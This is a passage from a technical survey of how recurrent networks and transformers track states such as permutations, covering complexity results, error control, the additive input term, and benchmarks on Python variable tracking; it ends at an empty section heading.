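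The problem is complete for L even when the edges are sorted. Merrill and colleagues prove this by reducing the unsorted version, which was already known to be complete, to the sorted one. They make many numbered copies of the graph and let each edge lead from its starting point in one copy to its end point in the next. Every edge then leads to a higher number, and a five-step path in the original graph becomes a path along five successive edges between copies. Log-precision RNNs cannot solve any problem outside L, because a computer with logarithmic memory can simulate them by calculating one state at a time and overwriting the previous one.

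With polynomial precision, a single number s can store a whole stack of bits. An empty stack is s = 1. To push a bit v, the network replaces s with v + s/2, so pushing 1 onto an empty stack gives 1.5, and then pushing 0 gives 0.75. The top bit is 1 if s is at least 1, and otherwise 0. To remove it, the network subtracts it from s and doubles the result. Doing this twice from 0.75 gives 1.5 and then 1, which is the empty stack again. This update is nonlinear too, because it depends on the bit being removed.

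Each push onto a stack needs one more bit of precision. A few such stacks can simulate a Turing machine, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's proof. The network makes only one update per symbol, so Merrill and colleagues append blank symbols to the input to give it enough updates to solve a P-complete problem.

### Weighted automata in four layers

Linear RNNs can also do more than track finite automata when precision grows. A weighted finite automaton has a start vector α, a matrix M of numbers for each symbol and a final vector ω. Its output for a word w₁…w_T is

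```
f(w) = α M(w₁) M(w₂) ⋯ M(w_T) ω
```

For example, a weighted automaton can compute the value of a binary number with the matrices

```
M(0) =  1 0     M(1) =  1 1
        0 2             0 2
```

From (1, 0), the word 1 0 1 1 gives (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 5) and then (1, 11). The final vector selects the second entry, so the output is 11. This automaton has two states but can output infinitely many numbers.

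A linear layer with unrestricted transition matrices can run any weighted automaton directly. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 restrict their matrices, but Merrill and colleagues prove that four layers of either can simulate every weighted automaton over the rational numbers. They can therefore multiply a long list of 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1. Deciding whether a given entry of the product is positive is PNC¹-complete.

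The proof breaks each multiplication into steps that RWKV-7 can perform. In one step, it can overwrite one entry of its state with any weighted sum of the others. To multiply a vector by an n × n matrix, it computes the n entries of the result in spare entries of the state and then copies them back, which takes 2n steps. As in the construction for S₅ with two reflections per symbol, the earlier layers look up the next step in a table, and the last layer carries it out one block behind the input.

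DeltaNet needs more steps because its matrices are symmetric. To add one entry of the state to another, it multiplies three of them:

```
−1  −2       1/2  0        2/3  −2/3      1  1
−2  −1   ×    0   1   ×   −2/3  −1/3   =  0  1
```

With keys of length one, these matrices have β equal to 4, 1/2 and 5/3. The first has an eigenvalue of −3, well outside the range that keeps DeltaNet stable, so it can triple the size of part of the state.

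Multiplying a vector by an n × n matrix this way takes 8n² + 5n + 1 steps. For a list of 3 × 3 matrices, the network treats the running product as a vector of nine entries, so it needs 694 steps. It fits these into a block of 78 matrices, or 702 input symbols. Its lookup table has to cover every possible sequence of the last 1,404 symbols, and the number of such sequences has 670 digits. RWKV-7's table covers the last 18 symbols, which can form about 387 million sequences. The theorem shows what the architectures can represent, but a trained DeltaNet that multiplies matrices must be using a different method.

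The linear RNN of Terzić and colleagues, whose transition matrix is a product PD of a matrix P with a single 1 in each column and a diagonal matrix D, cannot simulate every weighted automaton unless NC¹ equals PNC¹. A diagonal matrix can move past P if its entries are rearranged:

```
D P = P D′
```

A product P₁D₁P₂D₂⋯ therefore splits into a product of the P matrices and a product of rearranged diagonal matrices. The P matrices come from a finite set, so computing their product is a word problem for a finite monoid, which is in NC¹. The diagonal part consists of ordinary products of fractions, which are also in NC¹. Each number in a PD model moves to exactly one entry, whereas in a general weighted automaton one number can contribute to several entries at once, so the number of paths through the states can double at every step. One PD layer can still simulate any deterministic weighted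 automaton, in which each symbol leads from a state to at most one next state and multiplies by a weight.

### What trained networks did

Merrill and colleagues trained two-layer networks on graph connectivity and on products of 3 × 3 matrices. They used 70,000 training examples, each with 1 to 100 nodes or matrices. They then tested the networks on 10,000 examples from each of three size ranges: 1 to 100, 101 to 200 and 201 to 300.

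| Task | Best on longer inputs | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Graph connectivity | nonlinear RNN | DeltaNet, RWKV-7, Mamba, transformer |
| Matrix product modulo a prime | RWKV-7, nonlinear RNN, DeltaNet | Mamba, transformer |
| Matrix product over the integers | RWKV-7, nonlinear RNN, DeltaNet | Mamba, transformer |

On graph connectivity, every network was accurate up to 100 nodes. Beyond that, the nonlinear RNN stayed close to perfect while all the others lost a lot of accuracy. The theory predicts this ranking, but the graphs were much simpler than the general problem allows. Each graph consisted of two separate paths, made by assigning the nodes to two groups and connecting each node to the next one in its group. The networks had to determine whether the first and last nodes were in the same group.

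In such a graph, an edge from node i to node i + 1 means the two nodes are in the same group. If the edge from node i skips node i + 1, or if node i has no outgoing edge, they are in different groups. A network can therefore find the answer by comparing neighbouring numbers and tracking whether the group has changed an even or odd number of times. This requires only parity, not the full power of L, so the linear networks' failure on longer inputs may have more to do with training, or with the range of their eigenvalues, than with the difference between L and PNC¹.

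In the task of multiplying matrices modulo a prime, the networks had to predict one entry of the running product after each matrix. With a fixed prime there are only finitely many possible products, so this is ordinary state tracking. RWKV-7, DeltaNet and the nonlinear RNN were nearly perfect at the training lengths and somewhat less accurate at longer ones, while Mamba and the transformer did poorly at all lengths.

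The integer version is closer to the PNC¹ problem, although the task is only to decide whether the top left entry of the final product is zero. The same three networks were perfect or nearly perfect at all lengths. Mamba did much worse but, unexpectedly, improved as the sequences grew longer. Some long examples may be easy to guess, because once a product is the zero matrix, it stays zero.

### The price in parallel time

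Nonlinear RNNs are more powerful than linear ones but harder to parallelize. With the best known methods, circuits for problems in L need a depth of up to log² n. For 64,000 to a million tokens, that is 256 to 400 rounds, compared with 16 to 20 for a depth of log n. Nobody has proved that shallower circuits are impossible, but finding them for every log-precision RNN would settle a long-standing open question. At polynomial precision, some nonlinear RNNs cannot be computed by circuits whose depth is a fixed power of log n, unless every problem in P can.

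These limits still allow a large speed-up over running the network one step at a time. *ParaRNN*, by Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), uses Newton's method for this. It starts with a guess for the states at all positions and then corrects them together. If f is the update function and Jₜ its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the old state, the corrections δₜ satisfy

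```
δₜ = Jₜ δₜ₋₁ + f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) − hₜ
```

The corrections follow a linear RNN with Jₜ as its transition matrix, so a parallel scan can compute them all at once. The program repeats this process until each state follows from the one before it. This takes one round for a linear RNN and at most as many rounds as the sequence has steps for a nonlinear one, but the method is useful only if a few rounds are enough.

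Three rounds were enough for the modified LSTM and GRU networks that Danieli and colleagues trained, and their program ran up to 665 times faster than a simple sequential one. They trained both designs with about 7 billion parameters. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 and the GRU 9.19, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba-2. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

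To keep the scan's computation manageable, however, they replaced the matrices that multiply the old state with diagonal ones, so each unit of the layer evolves without influence from the others. Single layers of both networks still solved parity perfectly, while Mamba-2 and a transformer were close to guessing. But a network can track parity with a single number, and the researchers did not test whether such layers can compose permutations.

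*Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) links the number of rounds a network needs to its Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences between states grow. If the exponent is negative, differences shrink, and Newton's method takes at most on the order of (log T)² time for a sequence of length T. Merrill and colleagues note that this matches the depth they expect from circuit theory. If the exponent is positive, the system is chaotic and the method converges too slowly to be useful.

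Tracking permutations fits neither case well. The guarantee assumes that differences shrink throughout the state space, so the starting state eventually stops affecting the network's state. But a network that composes permutations must keep different starting states distinct indefinitely. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) includes a test on the S₅ word problem, written as a linear recurrence. Newton's method with full Jacobians solved it in one round, as it must for a linear system. Three methods that need less computation per round, including one that approximates the Jacobians, took nearly as many rounds as there were steps. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) may offer a compromise, using approximate Jacobians that let DeltaNet's fast training algorithm carry out each round.

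Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, instead accept that training has to go step by step and try to make each step worth its cost. Their layer has a matrix state, like a linear-attention layer, but a nonlinear update:

```
Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁ W + kₜvₜᵀ)
Hₜ = fₜ Hₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) Zₜ
```

Here W is the same for all inputs, and the gate fₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the input. The tanh function keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so the state stays bounded for any W.

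On S₃, all the networks trained on sequences of 128 permutations. M²RNN and a GRU kept at least 99.5% accuracy up to length 512. Gated DeltaProduct with two reflections was nearly perfect up to length 256 but less accurate on longer sequences, although it can represent an exact solution. Gated DeltaNet did not learn the task, even with negative eigenvalues.

Older nonlinear RNNs were also poor language models. Mishra and colleagues attribute this mostly to the networks' small states. In models with about 410 million parameters, a simple RNN with a state of 1,360 numbers had a perplexity of 33.45 on Wikipedia text. M²RNN, with a state of 86,016 numbers and a forget gate, reached 22.97, about the same as Mamba-2.

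A model may need only a few nonlinear layers. In a 7-billion-parameter model that combines Gated DeltaNet with attention, replacing a single recurrent layer with M²RNN lowered the perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07. Replacing all the recurrent layers lowered it only to 13.00. The improvement was smaller in a similar model based on Mamba-2, from 13.10 to 13.01. Mishra and colleagues attribute the improvements to the nonlinear update, but perplexity does not measure whether the models use the new layer to track states.

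At 16,000 tokens, the model with one M²RNN layer trained at a speed within 6% of the Gated DeltaNet model's. The slowdown grows when a sequence is so long that it must be split across several processors, because each processor must wait for the previous one to send the nonlinear layer's state. At 128,000 tokens on eight processors, adding one such layer made the Mamba-2 model train 26% more slowly in the worst case, where the processors had no other work to do while they waited.

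## Why an exact solution can still fail on long sequences

Gated DeltaProduct can represent an exact solution for S₃, but it lost accuracy on long sequences in tests by Mishra and colleagues. Researchers have offered three explanations for such failures: a linear update cannot correct errors in its state, the additive input term may introduce errors, and short training sequences may never reach the states that long ones do.

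### A linear update cannot correct an error

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) proves that a linear RNN that tracks a system exactly cannot shrink the errors that matter most.

Take parity, with h = 1 for even and h = −1 for odd. Two 1s in a row leave the parity as it was. Their two updates combine into a single update h → ah + b, which must return both 1 and −1 to themselves:

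```
 a + b =  1
−a + b = −1
```

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0. If the state has slipped from 1 to 1.1, it is still 1.1 after the two steps.

The general proof is just as short. Take any input sequence that returns every state of the automaton to itself, such as the same swap played twice, and let h → Ah + b be the network's combined update for that sequence. If the vectors c and c′ stand for two different states, then

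```
A(c − c′) = (Ac + b) − (Ac′ + b) = c − c′
```

So A leaves the difference between any two state vectors unchanged, along with every linear combination of such differences. An error that moves the network from one state vector towards another is a multiple of such a difference, so it never shrinks. Errors in other directions may shrink under A, but they matter less because they do not point towards a wrong state.

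A nonlinear update avoids the problem because its slope can vary. In the parity example, the combined update must have an average slope of 1 between the two states, so a linear update has slope 1 everywhere and can't shrink errors. A nonlinear function can be steep between the states and flat near them. For example, h → tanh(2h) leaves about 0.958 and −0.958 unchanged. Its slope is 2 at zero but only 0.17 at these two points, so a small error shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. A state of 0.8 moves to 0.922, then 0.951, then 0.956. A network that applies tanh(2h) for a 0 and tanh(−2h) for a 1 computes parity and corrects small errors in its state at each step.

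Only some nonlinearities help. In one-layer networks trained on S₃, tanh, ReLU and a function that sorts pairs of entries worked on sequences up to length 1,000. Layer normalisation and rescaling the state to unit norm failed even at the training lengths. Chung and colleagues suggest that these two operations treat nearly all directions alike, so they cannot correct errors in some directions while keeping the states apart, but have not proved this.

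The theorem does not imply that every linear network fails. If nothing introduces an error, as in Yggdrasil's integer solution for S₅, there is nothing to correct. But training usually finds only an approximate solution. Suppose that each 0 in the parity task should leave the state alone but actually adds 0.001. After 1,000 zeros, the state for "odd" has moved from −1 to 0, halfway to the state for "even". In general, if the errors all push in the same direction, the network fails after roughly

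```
(half the distance between two states) / (error per step)
```

steps. Errors that point in random directions partly cancel, so they take longer to do the same damage.

### Training to length 60 and testing to length 1,000

Chung and colleagues trained networks on parity, addition modulo 6 and S₃, starting with sequences of two symbols and moving to longer ones, up to 60, as accuracy improved. They then tested the networks on lengths from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100. The table gives the greatest length at which the best of 81 runs was at least 90% accurate, with the result for one layer before the slash and for two layers after it. A dash means the network did not learn the training lengths.

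| Network | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| AUSSM | 1,000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
| Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
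| Tanh RNN | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Transformer | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | – / – |

AUSSM is a linear RNN whose complex multipliers all have magnitude 1. The token-gated RNN multiplies its state by a fixed dense matrix and then by gates that depend only on the current symbol, so it is also linear. The state-gated RNN is nonlinear because its gates also depend on the previous state.

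The two nonlinear RNNs reached 1,000 on every task with every random seed. Most of the linear networks did so only on parity. The exception was the two-layer token-gated RNN, which also reached 1,000 on S₃, but not reliably. Its average over three seeds was 467, with a standard deviation of 462.

Some of the low numbers can be explained without error correction, because the model cannot represent the task. One layer of Mamba cannot represent parity, and one layer of Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention cannot represent the other two tasks unless its gates can be negative. The results for addition modulo 6 with one layer of AUSSM or Gated DeltaProduct are better evidence that error correction matters. AUSSM can represent an exact solution and Gated DeltaProduct can come arbitrarily close to one, but they stayed accurate only up to lengths of 200 and 400, respectively.

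Parity is an easy test in this respect because one reflection of the state turns an error of 0.1 into −0.1, the next one turns it back, and the decoder only has to tell positive from negative. If a network stores k states as equally spaced points on a circle, the decoder tolerates an error of 180/k degrees, which is 90 degrees for parity and 30 degrees for addition modulo 6.

Chung and colleagues also tested error correction by adding a little random noise to the state at step 20 of an S₃ sequence and comparing the result with an undisturbed run. In the tanh RNN, the difference between the two runs shrank to about five millionths of its original size. In Mamba with negative multipliers and in Gated DeltaProduct, it shrank only to a little under half. In these two models, multipliers smaller than one shrink the distances between states along with the error, so the error was not really corrected.

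In the one-layer token-gated RNN, the difference grew by a factor of about 400 billion by step 500. The network was still at least 90% accurate at that length, because the distances between its states had grown too. The theorem assumes that each state keeps the same vector throughout, so it does not describe this solution exactly.

The decoder's accuracy depends on the ratio of the errors to the distances between states. This ratio was measured by grouping the network's states by the correct answer, then dividing the average distance of a state from its group's centre by the smallest distance between two centres. When the ratio is below 0.5, a state at the average distance is closer to its own centre than to any other. Across 107 runs on S₃, the step at which the ratio passed 0.5 correlated strongly with how long the network stayed accurate (0.87 on logarithmic scales). Accuracy typically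 fell below 90% later, when the ratio was about 0.97.

Some correlation is expected, because a decoder must make mistakes once the groups overlap. The measurements show that the networks fail gradually as errors build up, but they don't show where the errors come from. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the per-step error in their formula from a trained network.

### Removing the additive input term

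Every linear network in the table has an additive input term, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the linear update. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, trained the same linear network with and without it. The network has one layer and a state of 112 numbers, and its transition matrix is a product of full reflections:

```
hₜ = Rᵣ(xₜ) ⋯ R₁(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + bₜ
```

The reflections alone can represent every task in the study, so the network does not need bₜ. Each task uses two input symbols, and the network has to report the position of one object rather than the whole permutation. Howe trained on sequences of 32 symbols and tested up to position 512. The 202 runs, with five seeds for each main comparison, took under an hour in total on one graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions before the runs, though only in the project's own code repository.

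The table gives the median accuracy at position 512 for networks with as many reflections as the task requires. All of these networks had perfect accuracy at position 32.

| Task | With bₜ | Without bₜ | bₜ set to zero after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Addition modulo 3 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| S₄ | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| A₅ | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S₅ | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

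On S₅, removing the term raised accuracy from 0.20, which is what guessing among five positions gives, to 1.00.

The results in the last column contradicted Howe's prediction that the networks relied on the additive term to fit the training sequences. In all 49 runs that had learned the training length, setting the term to zero left accuracy at that length intact. It also restored accuracy at position 512 in 18 of 20 runs on parity, S₄, A₅ and S₅, without retraining. The networks had already learned reflections that work for long sequences, but the additive term was interfering with them.

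Training can make even an exact solution inaccurate on long sequences. Howe started some networks at a hand-built solution for S₅ with the additive term at zero. During training the term grew, and accuracy at position 512 fell to 0.23, while networks without the term stayed at 1.00.

Howe tentatively suggests that training keeps rewarding larger outputs because they make the network's answers more confident. The additive term can produce them by lengthening the state vector, which reflections cannot do. The resulting drift is harmless over 32 symbols but makes the network fail over 512. This explanation is incomplete because larger readout weights could also produce larger outputs.

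Networks failed on addition modulo 3 with or without the additive term. With four reflections and no additive term, median accuracy at position 512 was 0.00, which is worse than guessing and suggests a steady drift to the wrong answer. The task needs a rotation of exactly 120 degrees. If a network rotates its state by 120.2 degrees instead, the error after 300 rotations is 60 degrees, halfway to the next state. The network did learn A₅, which contains no swaps. This contradicts Howe's suspicion, based on an earlier pilot, that a network learns an exact solution only if one of the input symbols is a swap. Howe leaves open why addition modulo 3 is different.

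In *Symmetry in Time*, Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026) remove such drift by rounding. After training, they replace each complex multiplier with the nearest number whose n-th power is exactly 1, using the smallest n that makes the network perfect on validation data. For A₅ and S₅, they use quaternions, which describe three-dimensional rotations with four numbers and needed no rounding. Their networks had no additive term and were trained on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols. The best of three runs was perfect up to length 1,000 on every A₅ and S₅ task.

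These networks cannot shrink errors either, because multiplying by a quaternion of length one preserves every distance. But they can stay correct on long sequences if the error per step is small enough. Shikder and colleagues proved that if each transition is within ε of an exact one and never lengthens the state, and if the decoder tolerates an error of r, then the network is correct on every sequence shorter than r/ε. With a tolerance of 0.1 and an error of 0.0001 per step, for example, the network is correct on every sequence of fewer than 1,000 symbols.

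The results without an additive term therefore do not contradict the theorem of Chung and colleagues, but they weaken it as an explanation of failure. Howe's networks could not correct errors with or without the term, yet without it they stayed accurate at 16 times the training length. However, Howe's account does not explain the drift in addition modulo 3, which is the kind of failure that uncorrected errors should produce.

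### Where the additive term is harmless or useful

Howe limits the claim to ordinarily trained linear RNNs built from reflections, on tasks that the transitions alone can solve. Even there, setting the additive term to zero worked less well when the network had more reflections than it needed, restoring only one or two of five runs on parity. Howe does not recommend removing the term from language models, where it carries the content of the text. The linear RNN of Terzić and colleagues has an additive term and still tracks S₅ on long sequences.

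Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained networks on sequences of at most 10 symbols and tested them on sequences of 500. With additive terms, a network built from rotations did no better than guessing on modular addition, but the terms made no difference to a network with unrestricted matrices. Without additive terms, the state can be rescaled at any step without changing the answer, which matters when the state holds probabilities.

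*On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* trained networks on two groups of 60 elements, using sequences up to length 90, and tested them on sequences up to length 600. On a commutative group, removing the additive term from a complex diagonal network with a linear readout raised its accuracy from 65.8% to 100%. The other group, the rotations and reflections of a regular 30-sided polygon, does not commute, so a single diagonal layer needs the term to record the order of the inputs. On that group, the diagonal network reached 61.0% at best with the term and 8.35% without it. A network with dense matrices and an additive term scored 100% on both groups.

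Components other than the additive term can also hide a good solution. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds reflections to Mamba-3, a linear RNN with complex multipliers. After training on S₅ sequences of 64 symbols, the modified network was still accurate at 128 symbols but got worse on longer sequences. Switching off RoPE, which applies its own rotations, gave perfect accuracy up to length 512 in all five runs.

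### States that training never reaches

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose the unexplored states hypothesis to explain this failure in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. If short training sequences produce only some of the states that long ones do, training may fit the network to those states and leave it inaccurate on the rest.

The evidence comes mainly from language models. In a Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the values in the state nearly doubled between position 2,048 and position 8,192. In another Mamba-2 model, predictions on long texts broke down only after unusually long training, which suggests that the model had overfitted to the states that occur early in a text.

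The researchers then trained existing models a little further with nonzero starting states. Random noise as the starting state barely helped. Noise with the same mean and variance as real final states helped the smaller models but not the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Starting from the actual final state of another text worked for all of them. After 100 steps of this training, Mamba-2 models trained on 2,048 tokens could handle about 32,000, and 500 steps extended this to 128,000.

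This method, called state passing, may help less with permutations. In ordinary text, distant words usually matter little, so a network can keep its state in a familiar range by forgetting them. State passing did reduce the influence of distant words on the models' predictions. But a network that computes parity cannot forget a single symbol. On a task that required copying a sequence exactly, state passing raised accuracy from 0.27 to only 0.47 at three times the longest training length.

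Howe argues that unexplored states cannot explain the failures in the reflection networks, because training ruined even solutions that were exact at the start. This shows that poor coverage of states is not needed to start the failures, but better coverage might still help. Once the additive term has grown, the state drifts, and by step 500 it reaches states that never occur in a training sequence of 32 symbols. Longer sequences or state passing would include some of these states, so training would penalise the drift. Howe trained every network on sequences of 32 symbols, so the experiment does not test this.

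All three explanations involve states at long lengths that differ from those in training, and none involves a lack of expressive power. As a remedy, Chung and colleagues propose nonlinear updates, which give up the exact parallel scan, whereas state passing changes only the training.

One experiment in *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization* comes close to testing state passing on permutations. It trained a dense linear network with an additive term, and an LSTM, on sequences of at most 8 symbols, each starting from a random state of the A₅ automaton. The best of three runs of the linear network was 100% accurate on sequences of up to 500 symbols, as was the LSTM. When the training sequences had at most 4 symbols, the linear network scored 31.5% and the LSTM 14.7%. The experiment did not include a fixed starting state for comparison, so we don't know how much the random starts contributed.

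## Tracking permutations in code and in trained language models

Most of the experiments so far gave the network a label for every step. After reading each permutation, the network predicted the product up to that point, and training compared this prediction with the right answer. Language models learn to predict the next token of a text without such labels, and a program may rearrange its variables for fifty lines before it prints one of them.

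### Permutations as a Python session

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems and colleagues rewrite permutation composition as the record of an interactive Python session. The shell game's L R L R could look like this:

```
>>> a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
>>> a, b = b, a
>>> b, c = c, b
>>> print(b)
3
>>> a, b = b, a
>>> b, c = c, b
>>> print(c)
2
```

The network trains on the whole text, but only its predictions of the printed values show whether it has tracked the variables, because the swaps are random and no model can predict the next one. Each print reveals only part of the state, so that the model can't ignore everything before that point. With five variables, one printed value narrows the 120 possible orders to 24.

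The task gets harder as prints become rarer. If each print shows one of five variables at random, the value it shows was last printed about five prints earlier, on average. A model can then find the value by following about five permutations when there is a print after every command, but has to follow about 40 when there is one after every eighth command.

Siems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on sessions with five variables and 64 commands. When the commands were swaps, accuracy dropped quickly as prints became less frequent, from one after every command to one after every fourth. When the commands were arbitrary permutations, the model did not learn the task. These are failures of training and cannot be explained by the TC⁰ limit, which concerns inputs of unlimited length. The experiment included no recurrent model for comparison.

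The researchers then trained three networks of about 280 million parameters from scratch: a transformer, DeltaNet with β up to 1, and DeltaNet with β up to 2. Each command was an arbitrary permutation of five variables. Training had four stages, starting with 8 commands and a print after each, and ending with 64 commands and a print after every eighth. On sessions of 128 commands with a print after every sixteenth, only DeltaNet with β up to 2 tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five runs.

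In experiments by Grazzi and colleagues, DeltaNet failed to track arbitrary permutations of five objects when each permutation was a single symbol, which allows each layer only one reflection per permutation. In Python code, a permutation spans a whole line of tokens, so a layer can apply several reflections per permutation.

The sessions are still much simpler than real programs, which have loops, functions, and swaps that may depend on random or hidden values.

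### The head that does the tracking

A DeltaNet layer needs β = 2 to swap two entries of its state without loss, so Siems and colleagues looked for heads that use this value. They ran the trained network on a session of 512 commands and recorded β for all 8 heads in each of its 18 layers. Values above 1 were common, but only head 3 in layer 12 consistently set β to 2.

The keys of this head also varied in far fewer directions than those of any other head. This fits the theory, because the keys for swaps among five objects, such as (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, all lie in a four-dimensional space, while each head has 128 dimensions.

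To test whether the head does the tracking, the researchers gradually reduced the range of β in one head of layer 12 at a time, until its eigenvalues could no longer be negative. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this to head 3 and did not change for any other head, so the network relies on head 3's reflections. Earlier layers must also contribute by turning the text of each command into suitable keys. The intervention covered only layer 12, so the network may also need negative eigenvalues in other layers.

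### Following a pointer into a list

Programs often use a variable they have tracked to look something up:

```
bits = [0, 1, 1, 0]
a, b, c = 2, 0, 3
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
assert bits[c] == 1
```

To predict the final 1, a model has to work out that c is now 2 and then find the entry at position 2 of the list, counting from 0. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, call this state-based recall. They prove that neither recurrent layers nor attention layers are enough on their own when there are five pointers and the inputs can be arbitrarily long. Recurrent layers have a state of limited size, which cannot hold an arbitrarily long list. Attention layers can look up any entry but cannot follow the swaps unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.

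A hybrid model, which has both attention and recurrent layers, needs to switch between them only once, and the order does not matter. It can follow the swaps first and then look up the entry, or look up the entries for all five pointers first and then apply the swaps to them. If the input ends with enough blank tokens, a hybrid can solve every problem in NC¹. Its attention layers use Barrington's theorem to turn the problem into a list of permutations, and its recurrent layers multiply them.

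Merrill and colleagues trained small models on such programs, with intermediate `assert` lines in the tasks that involve swaps. The table gives accuracy with 128 swaps, 128 list entries, or both:

| Model | Following swaps | Looking up an entry | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | poor | near perfect | poor |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | 0.22 | 0.67 | poor |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | near perfect | 0.68 | poor |
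| Hybrid, β up to 1 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid, β up to 2 | near perfect | 1.00 | near perfect |

Guessing gives about 0.2 in the column for following swaps and 0.5 in the other two. Negative eigenvalues made a large difference when the model had to follow swaps and almost none when it only had to look something up.

### One benchmark, four levels of difficulty

StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, covers all four levels of difficulty with matched problems. Each problem starts as a program at the hardest level, which mixes swaps with assignments of new values. The three easier versions replace the copies between variables with increments, fixed values, or values that never change. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same assignments in the same places, so differences in accuracy should come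 from the kind of update.

The programs swap two variables in three steps, using a temporary variable. Each step copies one variable's value into another, erasing the value stored there. The hardest level therefore requires merging states as well as permuting them.

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on programs with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on programs with up to 64,000. Each architecture received the same kind of data, in the amount usually considered optimal for its size. On the three easier levels, Gated DeltaNet stayed accurate up to 64,000 assignments, with or without negative eigenvalues. On the hardest level, both versions were perfectly accurate at the training lengths. The version without negative eigenvalues (β up to 1) lost accuracy as soon as programs exceeded 256 assignments, while the version with them (β up to 2) stayed accurate up to about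 ten times that length. Hybrid models behaved much like purely recurrent models with the same recurrent layers.

Transformers did not generalise fully even on the easiest level, where each variable keeps its first value. Those without position encodings got worse as soon as inputs exceeded the training lengths, while those with rotary encodings, a common kind, kept working up to about ten times those lengths. Softmax transformers can represent a solution to this level even at fixed precision, so the failure must come from training.

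The models had the same training data and size, so these differences are good evidence about the effect of architecture. They do not show that Gated DeltaNet learned an exact solution to the hardest level. It no longer worked well by 64,000 assignments, as expected if small errors build up in its state.

The paper also examines the sensitivity of each program, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result. The median sensitivity is 0.08 at the two easier levels and about 0.75 at the two harder ones. Trained models made more errors on more sensitive programs. Sorting the training programs from least to most sensitive made almost no difference, except for a weak improvement in transformers with rotary encodings.

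In CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions, many programs have very high sensitivity and many have very low. The paper takes this as a sign that the harder kinds of state tracking matter for real code. But sensitivity hardly differs between the two harder levels (even a function that adds up a list is highly sensitive), so it cannot be used to measure how often code requires composing permutations rather than just counting.

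### Pretrained models on the same programs

The pretrained models did much worse. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* tested Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two models with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 is a transformer, while Olmo Hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer and allows β up to 2. The paper also tested smaller models trained on the same collection of text. Each model had to choose the correct final state from five options, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy. The researchers presented each program in six formats, including code, spreadsheet instructions and stories about people moving between rooms, and reported the best of the six results.

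On the easiest level, all models except the smallest transformer did well. When variables could receive new values, the two 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90% accuracy, and accuracy fell noticeably beyond 8,000 tokens, the length limit for most of their training texts. On the hardest level, every model performed at chance at every length.

Much smaller hybrids learned the same level when they trained on it directly, so limits on what the architecture can represent cannot explain Olmo Hybrid's failure. Training on ordinary text apparently rewards exact tracking too rarely or too weakly for a model to learn it. The Python experiments support this explanation, because the network there had many printed values to learn from.

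Format also mattered a great deal. Small models were nearly perfect on the easiest level when the programs looked like tasks from RULER, a test of long-context memory that hides "magic numbers" in unrelated text. They were close to chance when the same programs appeared as instructions for filling in a spreadsheet. A low score in one format may therefore show only that the model has trouble with the wording.

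The paper also tested four closed models that were current in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. These models had to write the final state instead of choosing it from a list. All four did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder ones, their accuracy fell as the programs grew longer, reaching chance level between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Reasoning models like these can write down intermediate states, but a program of that length may have thousands of assignments, and one error can make the answer wrong. Since the companies do not publish full details of the architectures or the training data, readers can infer little about either from the scores.

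Pretrained transformers may not follow a state from one change to the next. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined models given text about objects moving between boxes. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that extract information from a network's internal values, to recover the contents of the boxes, and found no sign that the models updated the contents of all boxes as they processed the text. CodeLlama-13B also didn't process the changes to one box in order from layer to layer. It seemed to gather them all at once at the last token, when the question about the box came up.

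### Effects on general language modelling

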